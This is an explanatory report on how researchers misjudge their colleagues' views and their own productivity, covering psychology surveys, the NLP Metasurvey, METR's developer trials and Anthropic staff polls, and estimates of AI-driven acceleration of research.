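Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published the best-known survey of questionable research practices in 2012. Such practices, like reporting only the studies that worked, fall short of fraud but make a false finding more likely. The survey also covered outright falsification. They emailed 5,964 American psychologists and received 2,155 replies. For each of ten practices, the psychologists said whether they had ever done it, then estimated what percentage of psychologists had and what percentage of those would admit it.

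The researchers promised one group of respondents larger donations to charity for more truthful answers. They measured truthfulness with a formula that compares people's answers with their predictions of everyone's answers. In this group, 35% admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, compared with 27% of the others. In the same group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some respondents without the incentive probably hid what they had done.

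The researchers could also use the psychologists' beliefs about their colleagues to estimate how common each practice was. They could average the psychologists' estimates, or they could divide the share who admitted to the practice by the share of those who had done it that psychologists thought would admit it. If 20% of psychologists admit to a practice, and psychologists think only 40% of those who have done it would admit it, the corrected figure is 50%.

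For falsifying data, the geometric mean of all three figures was 9%. Only 1.7% admitted it, so the two figures based on beliefs about colleagues must have averaged about 20%. The gap may mean that most falsifiers kept quiet. But people generally overestimate how common rare things are, so psychologists might have given much the same answer even if the true rate were 1.7%.

In 2016, Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz objected that the share of people who have ever done something doesn't measure how often they do it. If 60% of psychologists have used a practice, each in a tenth of their papers, it affects 6% of papers. Fiedler and Schwarz asked German psychologists whether they had ever used each practice and how often they repeated it, and arrived at much lower figures.

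A smaller survey by John and colleagues, of 133 people at a conference, partly supports this objection. Some respondents could choose from a range of frequencies, and 64% of their admissions were for "once or twice" and only 10% for "frequently". But this group admitted to six of 25 practices on average, while those who could answer only yes or no admitted to about four. Apparently some people who had done something once or twice answered no, so a yes-or-no question can also make a practice look too rare.

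### What language researchers thought their colleagues thought

The fullest evidence about AI researchers comes from the NLP Community Metasurvey, which Michael and colleagues ran in May and June 2022. The survey targeted people who had written at least two papers for the main NLP conferences and journals in the previous three years. They counted 6,323 such people and got complete answers from 327, about 5%.

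For each of 32 statements, respondents gave their own view and predicted what share of the qualifying respondents would agree, even weakly. These are some of the results:

| Statement | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem | 47% | 17% |
| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
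| Tests using only text can measure language understanding | 47% | 36% |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 36% | 50% |
| Models trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority | 56% | 58% |
| Anonymous review justifies limits on sharing papers early | 51% | 63% |
| Most published research in the field is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
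| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% |
| Researchers should use more insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |

The 30-point error about scaling was the largest in the survey. But respondents chose from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), and Michael and colleagues counted each choice as the midpoint of its band. No prediction could count as less than 10% or more than 90%, so noise alone would pull the averages toward the middle of the scale.

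Suppose 17% of people hold a view, six respondents in ten choose the correct band, and the rest spread themselves evenly over the other four:

0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × (30 + 50 + 70 + 90) = 30

The average prediction would be 30%, nearly twice the true share, even though most people knew the answer. By the same arithmetic, respondents choosing bands at random would average 50%. Michael and colleagues took the close match on AGI as a sign that researchers knew the issue was controversial. They may be right, but the match is less impressive because random answers would have come within eight points of the truth.

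In the table, average predicted agreement rises by only about two points for every ten-point rise in actual agreement. Individual respondents' predictions were even less accurate than these averages. Choosing the middle band for all 32 statements would have given an average error of about 16 points. When Michael and colleagues asked respondents how confident they were in their predictions, the "slightly confident" group had the smallest average error, 18.5 points, and the 5% who were "completely confident" had the largest, 20.9 points.

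Some of the errors can't be due to a pull toward the middle. Exactly half the respondents thought explainable models were on the wrong track, but the average prediction was 36%. Half also thought some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and predictions were again well below the true figure. For the statement about other disciplines, only 11% of respondents chose the top band, which was correct, although random choice would have put 20% there.

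In another question, which didn't use bands, respondents said where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from and ranked the options by how popular they expected each to be. The most popular answer, with 33%, was new ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. Only 12% of respondents had ranked it first, and respondents mostly expected hardware and data scaling to come first. They fairly clearly overestimated how keen their colleagues were on scale.

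### How good the yardstick is

Respondents were predicting the survey's own results, so their predictions can be checked exactly against the actual answers. Those answers are a weaker check on beliefs about the whole field, because the respondents may not represent it. Of the respondents, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 8% were in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26%. Among respondents, 73% were academics and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter.

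These imbalances may have affected some results. In academia, 85% of respondents wanted more insights from other disciplines, compared with 68% in industry. Even the industry figure is well above the predicted 53%. The scaling prediction could be right about the whole field only if about 49% of those who didn't reply agreed, nearly three times the rate among respondents. That is unlikely but possible, since only one person in twenty replied.

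The survey that inspired the NLP Metasurvey had a better sample. In 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers for their views on 30 questions, such as whether there is free will. Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that 47% of the 1,974 philosophers they targeted at 99 leading departments replied. PhilPapers, the online philosophy index that hosted both this survey and a parallel one, reports that 727 people, including 438 professional philosophers and PhDs, predicted the results in the parallel survey.

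Bourget and Chalmers (2013), in *What do philosophers believe?*, concluded that philosophers "have quite inaccurate beliefs" about how views are distributed in their profession. An unrepresentative sample is a less likely explanation here. If 17% of the philosophers who replied agreed with a statement that everyone expected 47% to support, about 74% of those who didn't reply would have to agree for the prediction to be right.

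Bourget and Chalmers were interested in these errors because a field's received wisdom may depend more on what its members believe their colleagues think than on what they think themselves. Michael and colleagues had a similar worry. A young researcher may avoid a topic they consider important because they expect reviewers to dismiss it, even if most reviewers would welcome it.

The NLP figures also predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the 17% is not a reliable estimate of how many researchers believe in scaling today. The predictions may have changed just as much.

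### Authors who knew the acceptance rate

Predicting colleagues' opinions is difficult partly because few people see the true figures. NeurIPS authors were given the usual acceptance rate in their survey, yet about half of the 9,907 estimates of their own papers' chances were 75% or higher, and more than 5% were 100%.

Rastogi and colleagues scored each answer by squaring the difference between the stated chance and the outcome, with acceptance counting as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower scores are better. An author who repeated the 21% in the question would have scored about 0.19 on average, and one who answered 50% for every paper would have scored 0.25. The most senior group, authors whom the conference had invited to oversee other reviewers, scored 0.33, and those it had invited to review scored 0.36. This difference could be due to chance, so seniority seems to have helped little, if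 at all.

Before review, the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance. The review process is too unpredictable to justify that much confidence, even if authors reasonably thought their papers were better than average. The conference sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. Since about a quarter of papers were accepted, this means that for nearly half the papers one committee accepted, the other would have rejected them. Even an author who knew that one committee had accepted their paper should have given it only about a 55% chance with another.

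Some authors may have exaggerated on purpose. Rastogi and colleagues had promised that reviewers and co-authors would not see the answers, but an author who feared a leak had a reason to sound confident. The results are also weak evidence of whether authors misjudged their field, since nearly all of them could have known that most papers are rejected and still considered their own an exception, much as Seymour Fox did with his curriculum team.

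### Practices that someone could count

AI researchers publish so much of their work that readers could check many beliefs about common practice by counting, including beliefs about how many random seeds experiments use. A seed fixes the random elements of training a model, such as its starting values, so repeating an experiment with several seeds shows how much the result depends on chance.

The random seed can greatly affect results in reinforcement learning. In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues ran the same algorithm ten times, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the averages looked like the results of two different algorithms. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues warned that reinforcement-learning researchers still often relied on only a few runs per task.

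It is much harder to measure how carefully researchers tune their baselines, the older methods against which they compare a new one. A paper can say that its authors tuned the baseline without showing how thoroughly they did so. In 2017, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tuned some standard language models thoroughly and found that these models beat newer designs that had seemed to outperform them. Researchers would have to rerun many experiments to learn how common this problem is, and readers who trust the published comparisons will probably underestimate it.

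In 2020, Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux surveyed authors from two leading conferences about how they had chosen their models' settings, how many baselines they had used and how they had handled random seeds. The questions were about the respondents' own papers, so the answers don't show what researchers believe about their colleagues.

In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that chatbots had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for four AI conferences. In late 2025, Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, classed about 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as entirely AI-generated. The same year, the publisher Frontiers released a survey of about 1,600 researchers from many fields, in which just over half said they had used AI when reviewing.

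These figures are compatible because using AI once to tidy up a review is very different from having it write the whole review. A researcher asked "How many of your colleagues use AI to review papers?" could reasonably answer 20% or 50%, depending on which uses they count. The detectors also make mistakes, so their counts are less reliable than a list of accepted papers.

AI research seems to lack a survey that asks researchers to estimate how common particular research practices are and compares their estimates with a count. The closest model comes from psychology, where *The struggle to make transparency mainstream* combined a count of open practices in PhD theses with a survey of the people who wrote them. An AI conference could do something similar with its own papers and add a question about what other authors do.

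### Why researchers misjudge one another

Michael and colleagues suspected that a vocal minority had made scaling look more popular than it was. Only 18% of their respondents routinely posted on Twitter, while 58% followed discussions there without posting much. If 17% of researchers believe in scaling and each posts about it four times as often as a sceptic, believers will write 45% of the posts. That is close to the 47% of researchers whom respondents predicted would believe in scaling, but nobody has counted the posts, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is possible.

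Like-minded contacts are a weaker explanation for the overestimate. If people judge the field by their own circles, as the theory of social sampling proposes, those who believe in scaling should overestimate support for it and those who don't should underestimate it. Since 83% of respondents disagreed with the statement about scaling, the average prediction should have been low, but it was far too high. Contacts may explain why predictions varied so much from person to person, but not why most people made the same error.

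Reluctance to report one's own conduct is a good explanation only when people have something to hide. It probably lowered admissions of questionable practices, and admissions of some practices rose when respondents were promised a larger donation to charity. Researchers are tempted to overstate how much data they share, but checks of respondents' records found little sign of that. Opinions are harder to check, and some NLP researchers may have said they wanted more interdisciplinary work because it sounded good and committed them to nothing.

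Another possible explanation is that researchers must guess their colleagues' opinions from their work. In 2022, NLP researchers published many papers that tested ever-larger models on benchmarks. A reader could easily conclude that these researchers approved of the practice, although 88% of respondents thought the field focused too much on benchmarks. Many of them may have used benchmarks anyway because reviewers expected it. This would explain why so many of the errors were overestimates of support for what the field was already doing.

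Researchers who underestimate how many colleagues share data may not have seen them do it. Ferguson and colleagues note that open practices are not always easy to see, and a reader may miss a link to an archive at the end of a paper.

### What happens when people learn the true figures

In their review of beliefs about others, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Yang found that telling people the true figures usually corrected their beliefs. It sometimes changed their behaviour too, though often only shortly afterwards. In Saudi Arabia, for example, most young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. In an experiment by Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, 32% of the men who were told the true figure signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. A few months later, the wives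 of the men who were told were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

Researchers may respond differently, because an author who privately dislikes benchmarks still has to get papers past reviewers. The true figures would help most if reviewers learned them too. Michael and colleagues hoped their results would give NLP researchers a more accurate picture of one another, but testing this would require a second survey, which nobody seems to have run.

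Ferguson and colleagues suggest making open practices more visible, for example with badges on papers whose authors share their data. After the journal *Psychological Science* introduced badges in 2014, the share of its articles reporting open data rose from under 3% to 39% in the first half of 2015, according to Mallory Kidwell and colleagues. But the journal did not assign badges at random, and other changes in psychology may have contributed. In a trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, Anisa Rowhani-Farid and colleagues offered badges to a random half of the authors and found no noticeable difference in data sharing.

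The NeurIPS results show that authors can give estimates that are far too high even when they have seen the true acceptance rate. Seeing the rate may still have lowered their estimates, but the results can't show whether it did because every author saw it. A conference could easily test this by showing the rate to a random half of its authors.

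## What AI developers say about their own speed-up and what measurements show

The best evidence of how much AI speeds up developers comes from randomised trials, because researchers can't use logs to check a developer's claim to be three times faster. METR has run two such trials with experienced programmers. It has also surveyed technical workers and examined records inside Anthropic, where staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times in October 2026.

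### A trial in early 2025

In the trial by Becker and colleagues, the 16 developers had each worked on a large open-source program, for five years on average. Together they listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. After the developers forecast how long the tasks would take, each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They could use any AI tools on 136 tasks and none on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

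| Who estimated, and when | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, beforehand | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, beforehand | 38% less |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| **Measured** | **19% more** |

METR (2026) gives a confidence interval for the slowdown of 2% to 39% more time. Even at 2%, the developers' estimate afterwards would be 22 percentage points out. They estimated that they took 20% less time with AI, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast. The measured increase of 19% means they worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

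The developers had reported the minutes for each task themselves, so their own figures contradicted their overall impression. They could hardly have noticed, because each did only about 15 tasks. If task times typically vary by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to AI, the averages for eight tasks with AI and seven without would often differ by a factor of 1.4 by chance. Detecting a 19% effect requires pooling all the developers' tasks. Even then, the raw averages were 34% apart, because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be somewhat harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' forecasts.

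The correlation between the developers' forecasts and actual task times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, so the developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. That doesn't help much in estimating the effect of AI, because the difference between the times with and without AI is small, while both times are large and uncertain.

In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which would make people who judge time partly by effort think they had finished sooner.

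That can't be the whole explanation, because the outside experts made a bigger error without doing any of the work. They had a detailed description of the trial and an offer of money for accurate predictions, so their task was much like answering a seed question about a counterfactual. Many people in early 2025 evidently expected AI to speed up programming, and doing the tasks changed the developers' average estimate by only four points.

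The 19% slowdown doesn't apply to programming in general or to current tools. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their programs, and the size of those programs, contributed to it, so the same tools may have saved time on small new projects. The estimate of how far developers misjudged their speed is based on 16 people, and METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure.

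### Why the repeat failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to speed developers up. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, and METR considers both results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

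Some developers refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 75% on the other 40, or 33% overall. If the developer withholds 30 of those 40, the trial will show a saving of only 15%.

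METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when the coin toss meant they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. It also became harder to define how long a task took, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent (a program that carries out a task on its own) was running. If two jobs run side by side for an hour, it isn't obvious whether each took an hour or half an hour.

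METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates. The refusals are consistent with this, but they are evidence of what developers expect or enjoy rather than of time saved. The developers in the first trial also expected AI to help, and most kept using Cursor afterwards.

Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task would stop them from picking tasks, but even more developers would refuse to join, and the study would need more people to detect the same effect. Giving everyone the same tasks would also prevent this selection, but those tasks may not resemble the developers' usual work. METR is also considering shorter trials with higher pay.

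### What technical workers reported in 2026

A survey avoids these difficulties because nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR questioned the 349 technical workers mentioned earlier, who included software engineers, researchers, PhD students and founders. It asked about the speed of their work and, in three differently worded questions, about its value. The median answers were:

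| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed in March 2026 | 3 times |
| Value in March 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times, depending on wording |
| Value in March 2025, as recalled | 1.3 times |
| Value in March 2027, as forecast | 2.5 times |

The recalled figure of 1.3 concerns the period of METR's first trial, when developers using AI worked at 0.84 times their usual speed. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different people doing different work. Many of those who gave the recalled figure were academics, who may have written small programs from scratch, and for them 1.3 could be correct. They were also estimating value rather than speed, though METR thinks the two were close in the trial because developers didn't seem to change which tasks they did.

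The recalled figure is much closer to what people believed at the time. METR compares it with a perceived speed-up of about 32% in the trial, which is equivalent to the developers' forecast of 24% less time. Their estimate afterwards is equivalent to a 25% speed-up. If the survey respondents were similar to these developers, they may have remembered their old belief accurately, and any error was already in that belief in 2025.

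The agreement could also be a coincidence. Respondents gave figures for 2025, 2026 and 2027 in answer to one question. Someone who feels twice as productive now and remembers weaker tools will naturally choose a number between 1 and 2 for last year.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated its value. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, but they knew about the first trial and may have corrected or overcorrected for it.

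The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep using AI tools for that month. METR calls this weak evidence because an employee whose work doubles in value may not earn any more, so the benefit goes mostly to the employer.

### Speed and value

AI can make a researcher much faster without making their work more valuable. METR gives the example of someone who builds websites 30 times as fast with AI as without it. If this researcher spends 36 hours a week on ordinary work without AI and 4 hours on websites with it, the week's output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, or 3.9 times the 40 hours actually worked. But without AI the researcher would not have built the websites. If they are worth no more than another four hours of ordinary work, AI hasn't made the week more valuable.

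When people are asked how much faster AI makes them, they can answer for the tasks they would have done anyway or for the tasks they do now. The second answer is usually higher, because people take on more of the work that AI makes quick. METR suspects that staff at Anthropic answer for their current tasks. In METR's own survey, the median for speed was 1.5 to 2 times the medians for value, a smaller gap than METR had expected.

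Counting lines of code can make AI seem to speed developers up when it slows them down. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues found that developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take, even though the tasks took longer.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company now produces more code per person, closes more sales per salesperson and processes more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new AI tools. A signed contract is a better indication of value than a line of code, although sales and contracts are not research. The paper also finds that human attention limits what staff can do with AI agents. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Unread pages can raise measured output without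 making the work more valuable.

Questions about value are harder to answer, and people may not understand exactly what they mean. METR asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement. The question about copies should give a higher multiple, because four people sharing a job rarely finish it four times as fast as one, but METR didn't clearly find this. Respondents may have turned a general impression of AI's usefulness into a similar number whatever the wording, just as people use a general impression to estimate how often they go to the bank.

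METR recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, about the people at their company. These respondents are closer to decisions about AI spending and so might give less biased answers. Managers also judge other people's work, which should avoid some of the optimism that doctors and NeurIPS authors showed about their own. But managers can't see how the work would have gone without AI either, and a manager who argued for buying the tools has a reason to think they work. Nobody appears to have compared managers' estimates with the results of a trial.

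### Staff polls at Anthropic

Anthropic has asked its staff about AI's effect on their work across several generations of its models, and their estimates have risen quickly. A post that wunan quoted on LessWrong gives a median of 2 times and a mean above 3 for heavy users of an earlier model. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally first and didn't release to the public, the figure was about 4 times in a Slack poll of 130 people. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the average estimate had reached about 12 times for the company's best internal model.

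The methods were weak given how important the numbers were. Some of the earlier surveys had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. In the October polls, staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

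The figure of 12 was also a mean, which a few very high answers can raise. If nine people say 4 and one says 84, the mean is 12 and the median is 4. The gap between the median and mean for the earlier model suggests that high answers may have raised this mean too.

It is also unclear what staff meant. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes several meanings of "4 times more productive". It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, that AI is worth as much as having four times as many employees, or that AI does three-quarters of the work.

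Greenblatt prefers a measure called serial labour acceleration. It is how many times faster a company's staff would have to do everything, including meetings, reading and thinking, for the company to be equally happy without AI. At 4, each employee would in effect have four hours for every hour that passed outside the company. This is worth more than hiring three extra people for each employee, because the extra people would have to coordinate and some steps can't begin until others have finished.

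On this definition, Greenblatt guessed that AI sped up work at Anthropic by about 1.55 times in the Mythos Preview period, and that well-informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Greenblatt mainly objected that Anthropic had published a striking number without the question behind it.

### What happened to Anthropic's progress

If staff were 12 times faster, the company's models should be improving faster too. Between August and October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that the models were improving at about twice the historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) on well-specified tasks.

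The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not every choice in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and as Brinsa notes, METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

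The estimate also depends on which of Anthropic's own models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent models, including some that Anthropic had used only internally, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. People who looked only at public releases could more easily mistake the change for a single jump.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration, and attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

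Outsiders can't check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment*, METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can debate the benchmark trend, but the claim that AI caused it depends mostly on METR's judgement.

Anthropic's official estimates have been far below its staff's answers, so the company evidently doesn't assume that research moves 12 times faster when employees work 12 times faster. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version of this statement, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

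### From faster staff to faster progress

Faster staff don't speed up progress by the same factor, because progress also depends on computing power. Redwood Research published a rough formula by Greenblatt for how the two combine. Let L be serial labour acceleration and C the factor by which the company's computing power for experiments exceeds what it would otherwise have had. Then

speed of research = L^0.55 × C^0.45.

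If staff work four times as fast but have no extra computers, L is 4, C is 1 and research goes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. Researchers have more ideas and write the code sooner, but then have to wait for experiments to run. Doubling both L and C would double the speed of research, because the exponents add up to 1.

Research on better methods is only part of what improves a model. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to such research and one-third to training models with more computing power, which faster staff don't affect. This gives

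speed of progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3.

For L = 4, the result is 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.8. For L = 12 it is about 2.9. To double progress, L would have to be about 5.3.

Nobody has measured the exponent, and Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The difference is large:

| Serial labour acceleration | Progress, exponent 0.3 | Progress, exponent 0.55 | Progress, exponent 0.7 |
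|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| **Needed to double progress** | **21** | **5.3** | **3.7** |

Anthropic's own view was more conservative than any of these columns. When it reported the figure of about 4 for Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40. In Greenblatt's formula this would need an exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt was very sceptical. METR later assessed that progress had roughly doubled when staff were reporting 12, which supports this scepticism if the polls are at all comparable. Anthropic may instead have meant that its poll had no fixed relation to labour acceleration, in which case it was not predicting how fast staff would have to work when it gave the figure of 40.

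In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked in the other direction, from measured progress back to labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra reasoned that for capabilities to improve twice as fast, research on better methods would have to go about 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the exponent on labour is a half, so labour would have to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times.

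Cotra then allowed for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the company needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Greenblatt's formula leaves this out because it describes progress at a single moment. Cotra estimated that the necessary figure after several months at double speed would be perhaps 10, but stressed that it could be much higher or lower. Cotra also noted that 10 was close to the 12 that staff reported.

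The match between the poll and Cotra's calculation is less impressive than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. Staff answered an informal question about their own work, while Cotra calculated how much faster the entire research staff would have to be. If staff were reporting their speed-up on their current tasks, as METR suspects, a true labour acceleration of 10 should have produced poll answers well above 12.

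### How much of the gap is misperception

Staff said they were 12 times faster and METR estimated that progress was about 2 times as fast, but both estimates could be right. With the middle exponent, staff who were 12 times faster would make progress 2.9 times as fast, which is just inside the range METR considered plausible. With the low exponent, progress would be 1.7 times as fast.

A closer comparison should leave out acceleration that AI didn't cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, then AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8, which requires a labour acceleration of about 4.2 under the formula. The same calculation for METR's plausible range for progress gives labour accelerations from 1.7 to 9.3. The best single guess is therefore that 12 overstates serial labour acceleration by a factor of almost three.

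The survey and the first trial suggest how such a factor might arise. In METR's survey, the median for speed was about 1.8 times the typical median for value. In the trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Applying both corrections to the October poll gives:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Staff answer | 12 |
| Divide by 1.8 to turn speed into value | 6.7 |
| Divide by 1.5 for misjudged speed | 4.4 |
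| Apply the formula to turn labour into progress | 1.8 |

The result matches the rate that METR's estimates imply for AI alone. The steps reduce 12 to 1.8 by multiplication, so logarithms are the fair way to divide the gap. On that basis, misperception explains a little over a fifth of the gap, the difference between speed and value about three-tenths, and the difference between labour and progress nearly half.

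These shares are very rough, and the close match is partly luck. The factor for misperception comes from 16 developers who used much weaker tools, and even for them its uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 1.7. The shares depend even more on the exponent. If it is 0.3, explaining METR's estimate would take a labour acceleration of 14, and the staff answer would need no correction. If it is 0.7, an acceleration of 3.1 would be enough, and the staff answer would be almost four times too high. Most of the gap probably comes from comparing different quantities, but misperception could be anything from negligible to the largest single part.

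Discounting what developers say can also go too far, because someone who dismissed the polls as enthusiasm would have missed a real acceleration. The same two corrections reduce the Mythos Preview poll's figure of 4 to about 1.5, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55. But Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast, which is at or below the bottom of METR's range.

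The October poll is hard to compare with METR's measurement because staff were describing their most capable model at the time, while METR was measuring a year of progress, much of it made with weaker models. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff 12 times faster in Greenblatt's sense, the middle version of the formula implies that its next models should improve at nearly three times the historical rate. If the speed-up is 4.4 times, the corrected figure, progress would stay close to its present pace unless the AI itself got better.

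## What AI researchers say about past progress and its causes

METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed covers only one company. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has the largest collection of opinions about past progress in AI as a whole. It is best known for its forecasts, but it also asks researchers whether their own areas have sped up and what drove the past decade's progress.

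### How the survey works

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported the first round. Later rounds reached more people, but a smaller share of them replied:

| Round | Who received invitations | People contacted | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 1,634 | 352 (21%) |
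| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two | About 4,271 | 738 (17%) |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) |

Grace and colleagues published the results for 2022 and 2023 in a journal in October 2025. AI Impacts also lists a 2024 round, which the article does not cover.

Respondents in 2023 could receive $50. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the organisers first tried the survey on two groups of 1,003 people and offered payment to only one. The group offered payment replied more often, so the organisers decided to pay everyone.

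The 2023 survey took about 16 minutes because each person received a random selection of the questions. A question can therefore have far fewer answers than the survey has respondents. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each question about the causes of progress got only 59 to 71 answers.

The people who replied in 2016 had also spent less time in the field, averaging 8.6 years compared with 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents. In 2023, authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted.

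### Faster in the second half

Respondents named the AI area they had worked in longest and said whether it had progressed faster in the first or second half of their time there:

| Round | First half faster | About the same | Second half faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 11% | 24% | 65% |
| 2022 | 18% | 26% | 56% |
| 2023 | 17% | 23% | 60% |

The main text of the 2016 round's paper gives slightly different figures, 67% for the second half and 10% for the first. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in the area for five years, so they were comparing the period from roughly late 2018 to early 2021 with the period from early 2021 to late 2023.

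Grace and colleagues take these answers as a sign that AI progress accelerated during respondents' careers. They may be right, but most respondents could have chosen the second half for other reasons.

Researchers who remember a period perfectly can still disagree about whether progress sped up, because they may measure it differently. Suppose the best system in some area can do 1 unit of work at the start of a four-year period, and this doubles every year, to 2, 4, 8 and 16. It gains 3 units in the first two years and 12 in the next two, so a researcher who counts units will say the second half was faster. A researcher who counts doublings will say the halves were equally fast, because each had two. A third researcher, who goes by a test on which the system's score rose from 10% to 80% in the first half and to 95% in the second, will say the first half was faster.

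The mix of respondents also affects survey results, because researchers tend to move into areas where progress is speeding up. Suppose progress speeds up in two of a field's ten areas and stays steady in the other eight. If those two areas attract 60% of the researchers and everyone answers correctly about their own area, 60% will report acceleration, as in 2023, even though only a fifth of the areas sped up.

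People may also know more about the second half. Someone with five years in an area was often a student at the beginning and may have missed much of what happened then. Telescoping would push answers in the same direction by making some advances from the first half seem more recent than they were.

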